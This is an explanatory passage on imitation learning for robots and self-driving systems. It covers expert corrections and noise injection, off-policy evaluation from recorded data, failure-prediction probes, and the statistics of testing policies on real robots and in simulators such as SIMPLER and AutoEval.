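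More labels would not have fixed many of the remaining failures. In the sparse area, 61% of failures involved either trees outside the camera's narrow view or branches and leaves that were hard to see. In the dense forest, the drone did slightly worse after the second round than after the first, then improved markedly after the third. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers at least one policy in the sequence but does not ensure improvement in every round.

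### Experts who are not in control

The drone's pilot found labeling difficult. The joystick had no effect on the drone during these flights, so he couldn't feel how sharp a turn was and often steered too hard. He also had to react to unexpected moves, which delayed his labels. The researchers drew a line on the screen to show roughly where each command would lead, and let him label recorded flights at a third of normal speed.

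*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) explains that people rely on a machine's response to control it well. Letting the expert control a random share of the steps doesn't solve the problem, because the frequent switching feels like a delay in the steering. Poor labels also distort the measurement of $\varepsilon_\pi$. If the expert exaggerates turns while labeling, a policy that steers the way the expert normally does will get a high error.

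Kelly and colleagues address this by letting the policy drive until the human sees danger and takes over. The human then has full control until the car is safe again, and only the human's actions during that time enter the training data. This also limits the danger of running an early policy, provided the human can recognize trouble and react in time.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Each of three policies drove about a kilometer. The cloned policy left the road six times, the DAgger policy once, and the takeover policy never. They warn that the data are too few for statistical significance, and the difference between one departure and none is not evidence that takeovers work better than DAgger. In simulation, the takeover policy learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, and they suspect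 this happened because the human gave worse labels while controlling fewer of the steps.

Researchers now collect operator takeovers for vision-language-action models too. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot whose operator takes over when it gets into trouble and returns control after correcting it. The developers use the intervention rate, which falls as the policy improves, to help decide whether to collect more data.

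The intervention rate is harder to interpret as a measure of performance because it depends on the operator as well as the policy. With the same policy, a cautious operator will intervene more often than a tolerant one, sometimes when the robot might have recovered by itself, and the intervention makes it impossible to tell whether it would have. The policy's error on takeover data doesn't estimate $\varepsilon_\pi$ either, since those data come from moments of trouble and from states that the human's actions led to.

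Human corrections can also be more consistent in some directions than in others. For example, an operator may always lower a gripper to the same height but vary its sideways position. *BEE* (2026) trains a model to predict how a person would correct each proposed action and how consistent the correction would be in each direction. During reinforcement learning, the policy has to stay close to the predicted correction in directions where people are consistent, and has more freedom in the others. The average success rate was 91.2%, compared with 57.5% for RLT and 42.1% for DSRL, two other reinforcement learning methods. These results compare learning methods, so they don't show whether corrections help more than the same amount of additional demonstrations.

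### Adding noise to the demonstrations

Another approach keeps the expert in charge but disturbs the controls. If random noise pushes the car toward the edge of the lane, the driver has to steer back, and the recording then contains a recovery. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, choose the noise to resemble the learned policy's own errors. They train a policy $\pi$ on some initial demonstrations, compare it with the expert $\pi^*$ on expert data, and calculate

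$$\hat\Sigma=\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))(\pi(s)-\pi^*(s))^{\top}\big]$$

DART uses this matrix as the covariance of the noise, so the noise is largest in the directions where the policy errs most. It then scales the noise to match a guess at the finished policy's total error.

Four people used plain cloning and DART to teach a robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. With 40 demonstrations per person for each method, plain cloning succeeded in 49% of tests and DART in 79%. Doubling the noise lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because it made demonstrating too hard. Collecting data with DART was also much safer than running early policies. On a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the policies that DAgger ran during training earned 80% less than the expert.

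Noise also makes held-out error less misleading. In Laskey and colleagues' simulations, the gap between the loss on the expert's states and the loss on the robot's states was smaller with DART than with plain cloning. This agrees with the driving study in which squared steering error predicted success better when the held-out recordings included disturbances. But random noise imitates a policy's mistakes imperfectly, because it partly cancels out from step to step, unlike a policy's repeated errors.

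Laskey and colleagues note that noise doesn't help if the learner can copy the expert perfectly and has enough data. Their analysis also assumes that the noise doesn't change how the expert behaves. An expert can't always perform the task under noise, according to slides for the University of Washington's *Imitation Learning* lecture. For example, a surgeon could not reasonably demonstrate a delicate cut while a machine shook the scalpel.

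### A simulator and stored demonstrations

When new expert labels are unavailable, a simulator can still show which states the policy visits. Spencer and colleagues use this in ALICE (Aggregate Losses to Imitate Cached Experts), their reweighting method for the Goldilocks regime. ALICE weights each stored expert example by approximately $d_\pi(s)/d_{\pi^*}(s)$. Training on the weighted examples changes which states the policy visits, so ALICE runs the simulator again and recalculates the weights.

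Suppose a policy errs on 0.1% of steps in the center of the lane and 20% at the edge. The expert spends 1% of the time at the edge, but the policy spends 30% there. Ordinary held-out error is about 0.3%. Weighting edge examples by 30 and center examples by about 0.7 gives about 6%, which is the policy's error on its own states. If the policy was not trained on these examples, the weighted error estimates $\varepsilon_\pi$ without new labels.

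The estimate depends heavily on rare examples. Of 10,000 stored frames, only about 100 would come from the edge, and they would determine nearly the whole result. Spencer and colleagues often soften extreme weights by raising each ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This makes training more stable, but if the power is near 0, the weighted error is close to ordinary held-out error. An inaccurate simulator would also give the wrong weights.

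Another version of ALICE compares the states the learner and the expert reach next. It doesn't need the expert to have visited all the learner's states, but it assumes the learner can get back to the expert's usual states in a single step. Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that this is often a very strong requirement. Their benchmarks were also too easy to test this version.

### Labels the learner can't follow

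An expert's label may be of little use to a learner that can't continue as the expert would. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give the example of a robot that moves a peg close to a hole, as a person would, but can't insert it because it has no sense of touch. They argue that a learner that will inevitably make some mistakes has to interact with its surroundings to find out which ones are serious. Their method infers possible rewards from the demonstrations and lets the learner practice from a range of starting states, including states from imperfect recordings that it is more likely to reach on its own.

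## Estimating performance from recorded data

A developer with no expert to consult and no simulator may have recordings of earlier runs by human operators, scripted programs or older policies. Off-policy evaluation uses data from one policy to estimate how well another would perform. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend it where running the new policy would be expensive, risky, unethical or illegal.

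Demonstrations alone are rarely enough to estimate a new policy's performance. The developer needs to know how each run ended, but many robot datasets contain only observations and actions. The data must also include the results of actions that the new policy would take, including mistakes that the expert seldom makes.

### Reweighting recorded runs

Importance sampling treats the recorded runs as a biased sample of the runs that the new policy would produce, and corrects the bias with weights. Let μ be the policy that made the recordings, π the new policy, and $G_i$ the outcome of run $i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The estimated success rate is

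$$\hat v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where the product runs over the states and actions of run $i$. If π would produce a run twice as often as μ did, the run counts double. Chance events such as gusts of wind have the same probability under both policies, so they cancel and the developer doesn't need a model of the environment. The weights average 1, and the estimate is right on average, as long as μ sometimes takes every action that π might take.

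Even then, the estimate can be too noisy to use. Suppose that μ chooses each of two actions half the time and π chooses them 60% and 40% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8, and the mean square of this factor is

$$\tfrac12(1.2^2+0.8^2)=1.04$$

Over 100 steps, the mean squared weight is $1.04^{100}$, or about 50. A common rule of thumb divides the number of runs by this figure, so 1,000 recorded runs are worth about 20 runs of the new policy. Over 200 steps, they are worth less than one run. *Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) cites a proof that, under some additional assumptions, the variance grows at least exponentially with the horizon.

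The estimate is also more often too low than too high. A run with 50 of each action has a weight of only 0.13, and rare runs with very large weights bring the average up to 1. Most datasets contain too few of these rare runs. As a result, the policy usually looks worse than it is when the developer estimates its success rate, but better than it is when the developer estimates its failure rate in the same way.

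With a deterministic expert, the method fails wherever the learner would choose a different action. The expert gives its own action a probability of 1 and every other action 0. If the learner is also deterministic, a recorded run has a weight of 1 if the learner would have matched every action, and 0 otherwise. If the expert always succeeds, the policy that leaves the expert's path in 63% of runs has an estimated success rate of 37% and an estimated failure rate of 0%, whether it would then return to the lane or end up in a ditch. The two estimates don't add up to 100% because the weights average only 0.37. An average weight well below 1 is a warning that the data don't cover what the policy would do.

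In robotics, the developer often can't calculate the weights. *RoboFQE* (Deng, Shin and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot datasets combine data from teleoperators, scripted controllers and earlier policies, and rarely include the probability of each action.

### Fitting a value function

Fitted Q-evaluation doesn't need those probabilities. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to predict the total future reward if the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows π. When the only reward is 1 for a success at the end, the training target for each recorded step is

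$$y_t=\begin{cases}\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[Q(s_{t+1},a')\big] & \text{before the last step}\\ \text{1 for a success, 0 for a failure} & \text{at the last step}\end{cases}$$

During training, repeated updates of Q toward these targets carry information about the outcome from the end of a run back to its beginning. The estimate for the whole policy is the average of Q over the recorded starting states, using the actions π would take there. Unlike Q-learning, the method uses the value of the policy's own action instead of the highest value, so it avoids maximization bias at this step.

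The weak point is $Q(s_{t+1},a')$, because the action $a'$ comes from the new policy and the recordings may contain nothing like it in that state. The network then extrapolates, and later updates pass the extrapolated value back to earlier states.

If every recorded demonstration succeeds and γ is 1, a network that outputs 1 for every state and action matches all the targets exactly. The estimated success rate is then 100% for any policy, including one that drives into a tree. The training loss is zero, so the error can't be detected from it.

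Deng and colleagues therefore mixed in other data when they adapted fitted Q-evaluation to robots with cameras. On LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, they used 50 human demonstrations and 25 rollouts from partly trained policies per task. A vision-language model judged from the last image whether each rollout had succeeded, and was right 97.4% of the time. The average error of the estimated return ranged from 2.3% to 5.6% of the true value across the four groups of tasks.

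The comparison methods were world models, which generate video of what would happen if the robot took the policy's actions. The best of them was off by 54% on the group with the longest tasks, probably because errors in the generated video build up over the run. Deng and colleagues measured the true returns with 200 rollouts per policy, which leaves an uncertainty of at least 8% for the longest tasks. An error of 5.6% is therefore about as small as the test could detect.

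These returns are discounted, so they can be much lower than success rates. With γ = 0.99, a success after 270 steps counts for about 0.07, and the policy for the longest tasks had a return of 0.029 although it succeeded 43% of the time. The test also had favorable coverage, because the extra rollouts came from policies with the same architecture as the one being evaluated.

On CALVIN, where a simulated robot has to complete five tasks in a row, the estimate was too pessimistic. It gave the policy a 54% chance of completing all five, but the true figure was 76%. Deng and colleagues attribute this error to the recordings having few examples of the situations in which the later tasks begin.

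They also estimated the performance of three policies on a physical arm that stacked blocks, using 150 demonstrations and 100 rollouts of a fourth policy. The policies' success rates ranged from 33% to 81%, and the estimates were off by an average of 7.5% of the true value. The best world model had an error of 10.3%, but with only three repetitions, the two error ranges overlap.

Earlier comparisons had mixed results. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a study of 33 methods in which fitted Q-evaluation did surprisingly well for its simplicity. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) compared estimated and actual returns for 20 policies on each of 32 tasks and found an average correlation of 0.01. Adding a penalty against overestimation raised the correlation to 0.37.

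Much of the difference probably comes from how far a policy differs from the recorded behavior. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the rank correlation was above 0.9 on most tasks for behavior cloning and for another method that keeps the policy close to the data. It was quite low on the hardest tasks for a method that does not keep the policy close. These results are encouraging for developers who want to rank cloned policies.

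Training a policy against a value estimate and then reporting that estimate as its performance adds selection bias. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) found that value functions overestimated policies that had been optimized against them. Value functions trained separately on fresh data didn't have this bias, although their squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the recorded behavior.

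### Combining weights and values

A doubly robust estimate starts from the fitted values and uses importance weights to correct them. For a task with a single decision and reward $r_i$, it is

$$\hat v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\hat V(s_i)+\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\right]$$

where $\hat V(s_i)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the actions π would take. If $\hat Q$ is accurate, the correction averages zero and adds little noise. If $\hat Q$ is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the error on average. For longer tasks, the same correction applies at every step. On benchmark problems, Jiang and Li found their version much more accurate than ordinary importance sampling, and it remained unbiased.

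Another version, in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019), replaces the product of action probabilities with an estimated ratio of state frequencies, like the one in ALICE. This avoids multiplying many factors together.

Both versions need the recorded data to cover the actions the new policy would choose. Suppose the expert always brakes at a certain junction, the new policy always accelerates, and $\hat Q$ wrongly gives accelerating a 90% chance of success. Every action recorded there is braking, which the new policy never chooses, so every correction has zero weight. The estimate stays at 90% even if accelerating always causes a crash. The two ways of being right that make an estimator "doubly robust" apply only within the range of the data, and outside it the estimate's accuracy depends on how well $\hat Q$ extrapolates.

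### How close a run is to success

Recorded outcomes can mislead even when the data come from the policy being evaluated. A robot may drop a bowl, pick it up again, and be about to put it on the plate when time runs out. If the developer labels the whole run a failure, a value function trained on it will underestimate what the policy can do. Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026) try to correct this error, called truncation bias, in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*.

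Their value function runs from −1 at the goal to 1 for a state from which the policy never reaches it. For a recorded step from state $s$ to state $s'$, it satisfies

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)+\gamma\min\{l(s),V(s')\}$$

where $l(s)$ is −1 if $s$ is a goal state and 1 otherwise. In a successful run, the value $k$ steps before the goal is $1-2\gamma^k$. With γ = 0.993, that is about 0 at 100 steps and 0.51 at 200, so the developer can convert any value back into a number of steps.

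The first stage of training uses only successful runs. The second adds the runs that timed out and replaces $l(s)$ with the values from the first stage. If a state in a timed-out run resembles one from a successful run, it gets a similar value, and the minimum passes that value back to the states before it.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on a vision-language-action model moving a bowl and a policy placing a square nut on a peg, both in simulation, and on a person folding cloth with a remotely controlled arm. The simulated tasks had 200 training runs each and the cloth task had 150, half of them successful. The table compares the method with Monte Carlo evaluation, which trains a network directly on the recorded outcomes. It shows the percentage of images for which each method correctly indicated that the goal was within reach (in the final stretch of successful runs) or out of reach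 (in timed-out runs).

| Task | Within reach, two-stage | Within reach, Monte Carlo | Out of reach, two-stage | Out of reach, Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 98.0 | 70.1 | 92.4 | 99.9 |
| Nut and peg | 72.8 | 56.3 | 89.1 | 93.4 |
| Cloth | 64.3 | 20.0 | 92.3 | 99.1 |

A network that always predicted imminent success would score 100% in the first kind of run and 0% in the second. The two-stage method had the highest average of the two scores on every task, so its gain wasn't due to optimism alone. But it did become more optimistic. In timed-out runs of the bowl task, it predicted that the goal was within reach in 7.6% of images, compared with 0.1% for Monte Carlo. Some of those predictions may have been correct, since the robot might have succeeded with more time.

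Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method's estimates can be too high when successful and unsuccessful states look alike, and that they can't yet predict which way a given dataset will bias them. The experiments also don't test the method's estimate of the overall success rate. A developer could get that rate by counting successes in an unselected set of the same runs. The method is more useful for finding when a run went wrong.

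### Deliberately pessimistic estimates

A developer who can't remove the uncertainty can lower the policy's estimated performance to account for it. One way is to learn a model of the environment, run the policy in it, and apply a penalty wherever the model may be wrong. If performance is measured in costs instead of rewards, the aim is an estimate at least as high as the true cost.

Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\sigma(s,a)$ be an upper limit on the model's error after action $a$ in state $s$. The error here is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each next state. The model then sends at most $\sigma/2$ of the probability to the wrong states, and each wrong state changes the cost of the remaining steps by at most T. A penalty of $T\sigma$ per step more than covers this:

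$$J(\pi)\;\le\;\hat J(\pi)+T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat J(\pi)$ is the cost in the model, and the expectation is over runs in the model. An upper bound on cost is a lower bound on performance, so under these assumptions the estimate can't be overoptimistic.

The bound can easily be too cautious to be useful. If T is 100 and σ is 0.01 at every step, the penalty is 1 per step and 100 in total. That is the highest cost possible, so even a model error this small makes the bound uninformative.

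*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage* (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021) uses this penalty to train a policy. Its method, MILO (Model-based Imitation Learning from Offline data), assumes a small set of expert recordings and a large set of runs from a worse policy. The worse policy's runs are used to train the model on what happens after actions the expert wouldn't take. Imitation learning usually has no recorded cost, so MILO considers a class of possible cost functions. It compares each policy with the expert, penalty included, under the cost function least favorable to that policy, and looks for the policy that does best in this comparison.

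If the class includes the true cost and σ is a valid limit, then with high probability the learned policy's cost exceeds the expert's by at most

$$8T^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\min(\sigma,1)\big]+2T\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{2n_e}}$$

where $|F|$ is the number of cost functions in the class, $n_e$ is the number of expert examples, and the bound fails with probability at most 2δ. The first expectation is over the expert's own states and actions. The large dataset therefore has to cover what the expert does, but not everything that any policy might do. For T = 1,000, though, the average σ must be below 1/8,000 before the bound is lower than the maximum cost. The theorem explains why the method can work, and is less suited to predicting a particular policy's performance.

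The crucial assumption is that σ is valid. If there are only a few possible states and actions, the developer can calculate σ from the number of times each state-action pair occurs in the data. With neural networks, Chang and colleagues train several models and use the largest difference between their predictions as σ. If all the models make the same mistake, that difference is small and the estimate is no longer a bound.

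In experiments on five simulated robots, MILO came close to the expert on three and outperformed cloning on all five. Removing the penalty generally made it worse. The results depended heavily on the data. When the recordings came from a policy about half as good, MILO's score on HalfCheetah fell from 96% of the expert's to 1%, while on Ant it stayed at 99%. The experiments measured how well the learned policies performed, but did not test whether a penalized estimate would have stayed below their true performance.

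### Signs that the data have run out

Disagreement between models can also be a sign that a state is unfamiliar. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning* (2020), Brantley, Sun and Henaff train an ensemble of policies on random resamplings of the same demonstrations. The policies should choose similar actions in states the expert often visited, but their choices are likely to vary elsewhere because the data don't determine the action. The method, DRIL, treats a state as unfamiliar if this variance exceeds a high quantile of the variances on the demonstrations. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that avoids such states, which requires running the policy but not consulting the expert again.

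"Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning" (DRIL) bounds the policy's extra cost over $T$ steps by $3u\kappa\varepsilon T$. Here ε measures how well training optimizes its objective, $u$ is the cost of one wrong action when the expert then takes over, and κ is small if the ensemble disagrees strongly in every state the expert doesn't cover. In a three-state example where cloning's error grows quadratically with the horizon, κ is about 12 for any horizon. In 500 trials on this example, cloning did well on average but sometimes very badly, whereas DRIL's cost stayed close to the expert's in every trial.

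The theorem doesn't help if all the policies in the ensemble extrapolate in the same way. For example, if every policy has learned to keep braking because the car was braking a moment ago, they will all keep braking when the light turns green, and their disagreement will be low. Disagreement on the expert's recordings is also a poor guide to rollouts, because it is low on those recordings by design. The developer has to run the policy to find out how often it enters states where the ensemble disagrees.

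A network's internal activity may also warn of failure. A probe is a small model trained to predict something from the values a larger network computes before its output. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) placed a black rectangle over part of the camera image of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model. Its success rate on five simulated tasks fell from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe to recognize the last steps before a failure and tested it on steps from failed runs.

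The best probe separated these steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. Action disagreement had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than guessing. The researchers measured disagreement as how much OpenVLA's action varied when they slightly shifted the image, not as the variance of a separately trained ensemble.

The probe carried over poorly to another disturbance, a displaced camera image, where its AUROC fell to 0.689. A change of colors caused no failures in 100 runs, so it couldn't test the probe. Even the 0.972 may be too high, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and the probe might partly have recognized familiar scenes. The probe also raised an average of 3.3 warnings per undisturbed run, with the alarm threshold set at the 95th percentile of scores on such runs. Some of these warnings may have been justified, since OpenVLA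 failed 43 of 100 undisturbed runs in the main test.

Disagreement can sometimes help detect failures. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures disagreement between several slightly altered copies of the same model. Over 12 sets of modified LIBERO tasks, this method had an average AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.814 for sampling several actions from the unaltered model. When objects were in new positions, the figures dropped to 0.640 and 0.484.

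Probes probably detect visible progress in addition to anything specific to the policy. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict a score that is zero in failed runs and rises toward the end of successful ones. They compared pairs of moments from the same task and time step, so that neither the task nor the timing could reveal the right order. A probe of the vision-language-action model π0.5 ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. The share of variance it explained fell from 74% to 55% on tasks absent from its training. Probes of two general image models, not trained to control robots, explained almost as much (51%).

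The drop on unfamiliar tasks is larger when a probe has to flag a failure before it happens. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang et al., 2026) measured the share of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. Flagging runs at random from the start would score 20%. In simulation, the probe's score fell from 67.8% on familiar tasks to 39.0% on tasks requiring a skill it had not seen. On a physical robot, it fell from 47.6% on familiar tasks to 25.8% on new ones, not far above random flagging.

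Podolinsky and colleagues also chose alarm thresholds to guarantee both a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detection. Their procedure gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the target, because the probe couldn't meet the requested rates. When it gave one, both rates held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in only 40% to 86% of cases, since the guarantee depends on future runs resembling those used to set the threshold.

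What an alarm means also depends on how often the policy fails. If a policy fails in a fraction $q$ of runs, and the monitor flags a fraction $h$ of failures and $f$ of successes, the probability that a flagged run will fail is

$$\frac{qh}{qh+(1-q)f}$$

If a monitor raises an alarm on 80% of failed runs ($h$) and 20% of successful ones ($f$), 80% of its alarms are correct when the policy fails in half its runs, but only 31% are correct when the policy fails in a tenth of them. If a developer improves the policy and keeps the same monitor, a larger share of the alarms will therefore be false, even if the monitor works as well as before.

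## Measuring performance by running the policy

A developer who can run the policy can observe the states it reaches instead of inferring them from recordings. The result of a rollout includes the effect of covariate shift and doesn't penalize harmless disagreements with the expert. However, a run on a physical robot can take minutes, and someone usually has to put the objects back afterwards. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025) mention in *AutoEval* that comparing OpenVLA with its rivals took more than 2,500 rollouts and 100 hours of human labor. Most robotics papers use only a few dozen runs per policy.

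### What twenty runs can show

If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 runs, its estimated success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval given by the standard Clopper-Pearson method runs from 68% to nearly 99%. A policy with a true rate of 68% would do at least this well 2.5% of the time, and a policy with a true rate of nearly 99% would do this badly or worse equally often.

A policy that succeeds in all 20 test runs may still fail often. Since $0.86^{20}\approx 0.05$, a policy that fails one time in seven has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20. A perfect result in 20 runs therefore gives a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of about 86% on the success rate.

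The interval narrows slowly as runs are added. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that the 95% interval extends about $1/\sqrt{N}$ to either side after $N$ runs. The rule applies to measured rates between 25% and 75% and at least 36 runs. With 100 runs, the interval extends 10 percentage points to either side, and reducing that to one point takes 10,000 runs.

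Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, get a little more out of each run. The Clopper-Pearson bound is somewhat too cautious because the number of successes can only change in whole steps. Their bound smooths the steps by adding a random number U between 0 and 1 to the count. After 20 successes in 20 runs, the lower bound $p$ solves

$$(1-U)\,p^{20}=0.05$$

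With U = 0, this is the Clopper-Pearson bound of 86%, and with U = 0.5 it is 89%. The confidence level is exactly 95%, but two developers with identical results can report different bounds. If U exceeds 0.95, the bound is 100%, which few people would accept on the evidence of 20 runs.

### Looking early and picking the winner

These intervals assume that the runs are independent, that conditions stay the same, and that the results don't influence when testing stops. Suppose a policy has a true success rate of 60%, and the developer plans 20 runs but checks the results after ten and stops if at least eight have succeeded. This early check raises the average reported rate only to 62%, but it raises the chance of reporting 80% or more from 5% to 18%.

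Vincent and colleagues recommend writing the test plan, including the number of runs and the rule for choosing starting positions, before the first run. They also warn against conditions that drift during the test, such as fading daylight. Even with a plan, a developer who tests several policies and reports the best score can still overestimate performance, as with the ten equal checkpoints, so the chosen policy needs a fresh set of runs.

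Comparing two policies takes more runs than many developers expect, since both results are uncertain. Snyder and colleagues tested a vision-language-action model called Octo on putting a carrot on a plate, and it succeeded in 68 of 100 runs. It succeeded in 59 when distracting objects were present more often. Another policy, OpenVLA, succeeded in 76 under the original conditions. None of the statistical tests they tried found either difference significant at the 5% level, but that isn't evidence that the true success rates are equal. If the measured rates were the true ones, confirming the differences would take about 500 runs per policy.

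Running another 20 trials after an inconclusive result and repeating the test makes a false positive more likely. An ordinary significance test allows a 5% chance of a false positive each time, and the chances add up. For normally distributed data, testing ten times at equal intervals as the data come in gives about a 19% chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist. When Snyder and colleagues repeatedly applied Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, to accumulating simulated results, its false positive rate exceeded the permitted level.

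Their own method, STEP, lets the developer check the results repeatedly while keeping the overall risk of a false positive below a set limit. The developer chooses that limit and a maximum number of runs, say 5% and 50 runs per policy. STEP divides the 5% equally over the 50 looks, so that each adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk. Before testing, a computer works out which pairs of success counts are far enough apart to justify stopping at each look, whatever success rate two equally good policies might share. The developer then runs both policies once before each look and stops when their success counts match one of those pairs.

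Sequential tests save many runs when the policies differ a lot. Snyder and colleagues compared two checkpoints from one training run on a towel-folding task. The later checkpoint's held-out error was only 16% lower, but it succeeded in 92% of runs, compared with 56% for the earlier one. The tests needed 17 to 23 of the 50 available runs per policy to confirm the improvement.

Developers can also reduce the number of runs they need by recording how far the robot gets through the task. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), sequential tests on these progress scores need up to 50% fewer trials than sequential tests on success alone. However, these tests compare average progress, and the policy that gets further on average may not be the one that finishes the task more often.

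### Blind tests at Toyota Research Institute

A valid test can still produce a wrong result if the evaluator treats the policies differently. The TRI LBM Team (2025) at Toyota Research Institute took unusual care to avoid this in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. They wanted to know whether training one model on many tasks and then adjusting it to a single task works better than training only on that task from the start.

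For each arrangement of objects, the evaluator ran every policy once, in random order, without knowing which policy was running. Between runs, the evaluator restored the arrangement by matching the camera image to a transparent overlay of the intended scene. Reusing the arrangement kept any policy from getting easier scenes than the others, and the random order made lighting changes unlikely to favor any one policy. Each policy got 50 real-world runs per task and condition, about 1,800 in all.

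The team compared three pairs of policies, so it tested each pair at a third of the usual 5% significance level (the Bonferroni correction). It didn't correct across tasks, so a few of the many single-task differences may be false positives. Other people later rechecked about 27% of the scored runs and disagreed with the success rating in 2.3% of those they rechecked. That disagreement rate is small compared with the sampling error from 50 runs, but it would matter for a policy that is supposed to fail once in a hundred runs.

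The adjusted multitask models did better than the single-task ones in results pooled across tasks. Many of the effects were measurable only with more runs than usual, and the team concludes that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

Its own intervals describe particular checkpoints. They don't account for how differently the model could perform if the team trained it again with a different random seed. Codevilla and colleagues found differences between seeds in their driving networks, which show that this omission can be serious. It matters to a researcher who claims that one training method beats another, but not to a developer who will deploy the tested checkpoint.

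The absolute success rates also depend on the team's choice of tasks. The team aimed for tasks that policies would complete about half the time, because differences between policies are easiest to see at that rate. A 50% success rate in such a test therefore can't be taken as the success rate in a kitchen.

### Simulators built to rank policies

A developer can easily run a policy thousands of times in simulation, but the simulator may differ from the real world in ways that repeated runs don't reveal. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) therefore require only that their simulator, SIMPLER, rank policies in the right order.

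Li and colleagues concentrated on two differences between the simulator and reality. The first is how the arm responds to commands. They replayed recorded actions in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated controller until the arm followed nearly the same path as the real one. Seo's analysis of PD control gives a reason to start with these two settings, since they affect how much a policy's errors grow. The second difference is appearance. Li and colleagues pasted photographs of the real background behind the simulated arm and objects, and copied surface textures from photographs of real objects.

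To measure whether the order is right, they introduced *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV), which later studies have adopted. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$. For each pair of policies, the violation is

$$v_{ij}=\begin{cases}|R_i-R_j| & \text{if the simulator puts the two in the wrong order}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and MMRV averages each policy's worst violation over all N policies:

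$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j v_{ij}$$

Suppose three policies have real success rates of 20%, 50% and 60%. If the simulator swaps only the top two, the policies' worst violations are 0, 0.1 and 0.1, which average to an MMRV of 0.07. If it reverses the whole order, the worst violations are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4, and MMRV is 0.37. Rank correlation would fall by the same amount for a swap of any two adjacent policies, whether their success rates were nearly equal or very different.

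Li and colleagues compared six policies on simulated and real versions of the same tasks, using about 1,500 simulated runs. On the tasks for a Google robot, MMRV averaged 0.056 and the Pearson correlation averaged 0.92. An alternative that averaged results over many random variations of the scene did worse, with an MMRV of 0.143 and a correlation of 0.78. Three of the six policies were the same model at different stages of training, and these should be easier to rank than unrelated designs, as they were when ranked by held-out error. The pasted backgrounds work only for fixed cameras, and many newer policies use a camera on the robot's wrist.

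*PolaRiS* (2025) removes that restriction. A developer films the real workspace for two to five minutes, and software turns the video into a 3D scene that looks realistic from any angle. A conventional physics simulator calculates the contacts. Creating a scene typically takes less than an hour, including under 20 minutes of human work.

The study compared four vision-language-action models in six scenes, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per model and scene. The correlation averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. With four points per scene, a correlation of 0.81 or more would occur by chance about one time in ten if the real and simulated scores were unrelated and normally distributed. High correlations in all six scenes are much stronger evidence than a high correlation in one, but the six tests are not independent because they use the same four models.

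Before the test, each policy also trained briefly on a mixture of real demonstrations and simulated ones from other scenes. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. A developer who deploys the original policy is therefore relying on the score of a slightly different one.

In the same study, all four models scored between 90% and 95% on the simulated LIBERO tasks, although their real performance varied widely. Simulated tasks can't be used to rank policies if they are too easy for all of them.

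### Robots that test through the night

Zhou and colleagues built AutoEval, which tests policies on a real robot but automates the human's part of the work. To recognize success, they fine-tuned a vision-language model on about 1,000 images labeled as success or failure. To restore the scene, they trained a policy by behavior cloning on about 100 demonstrations of putting things back. Other software restarts failed motors and calls a person if an object falls out of reach.

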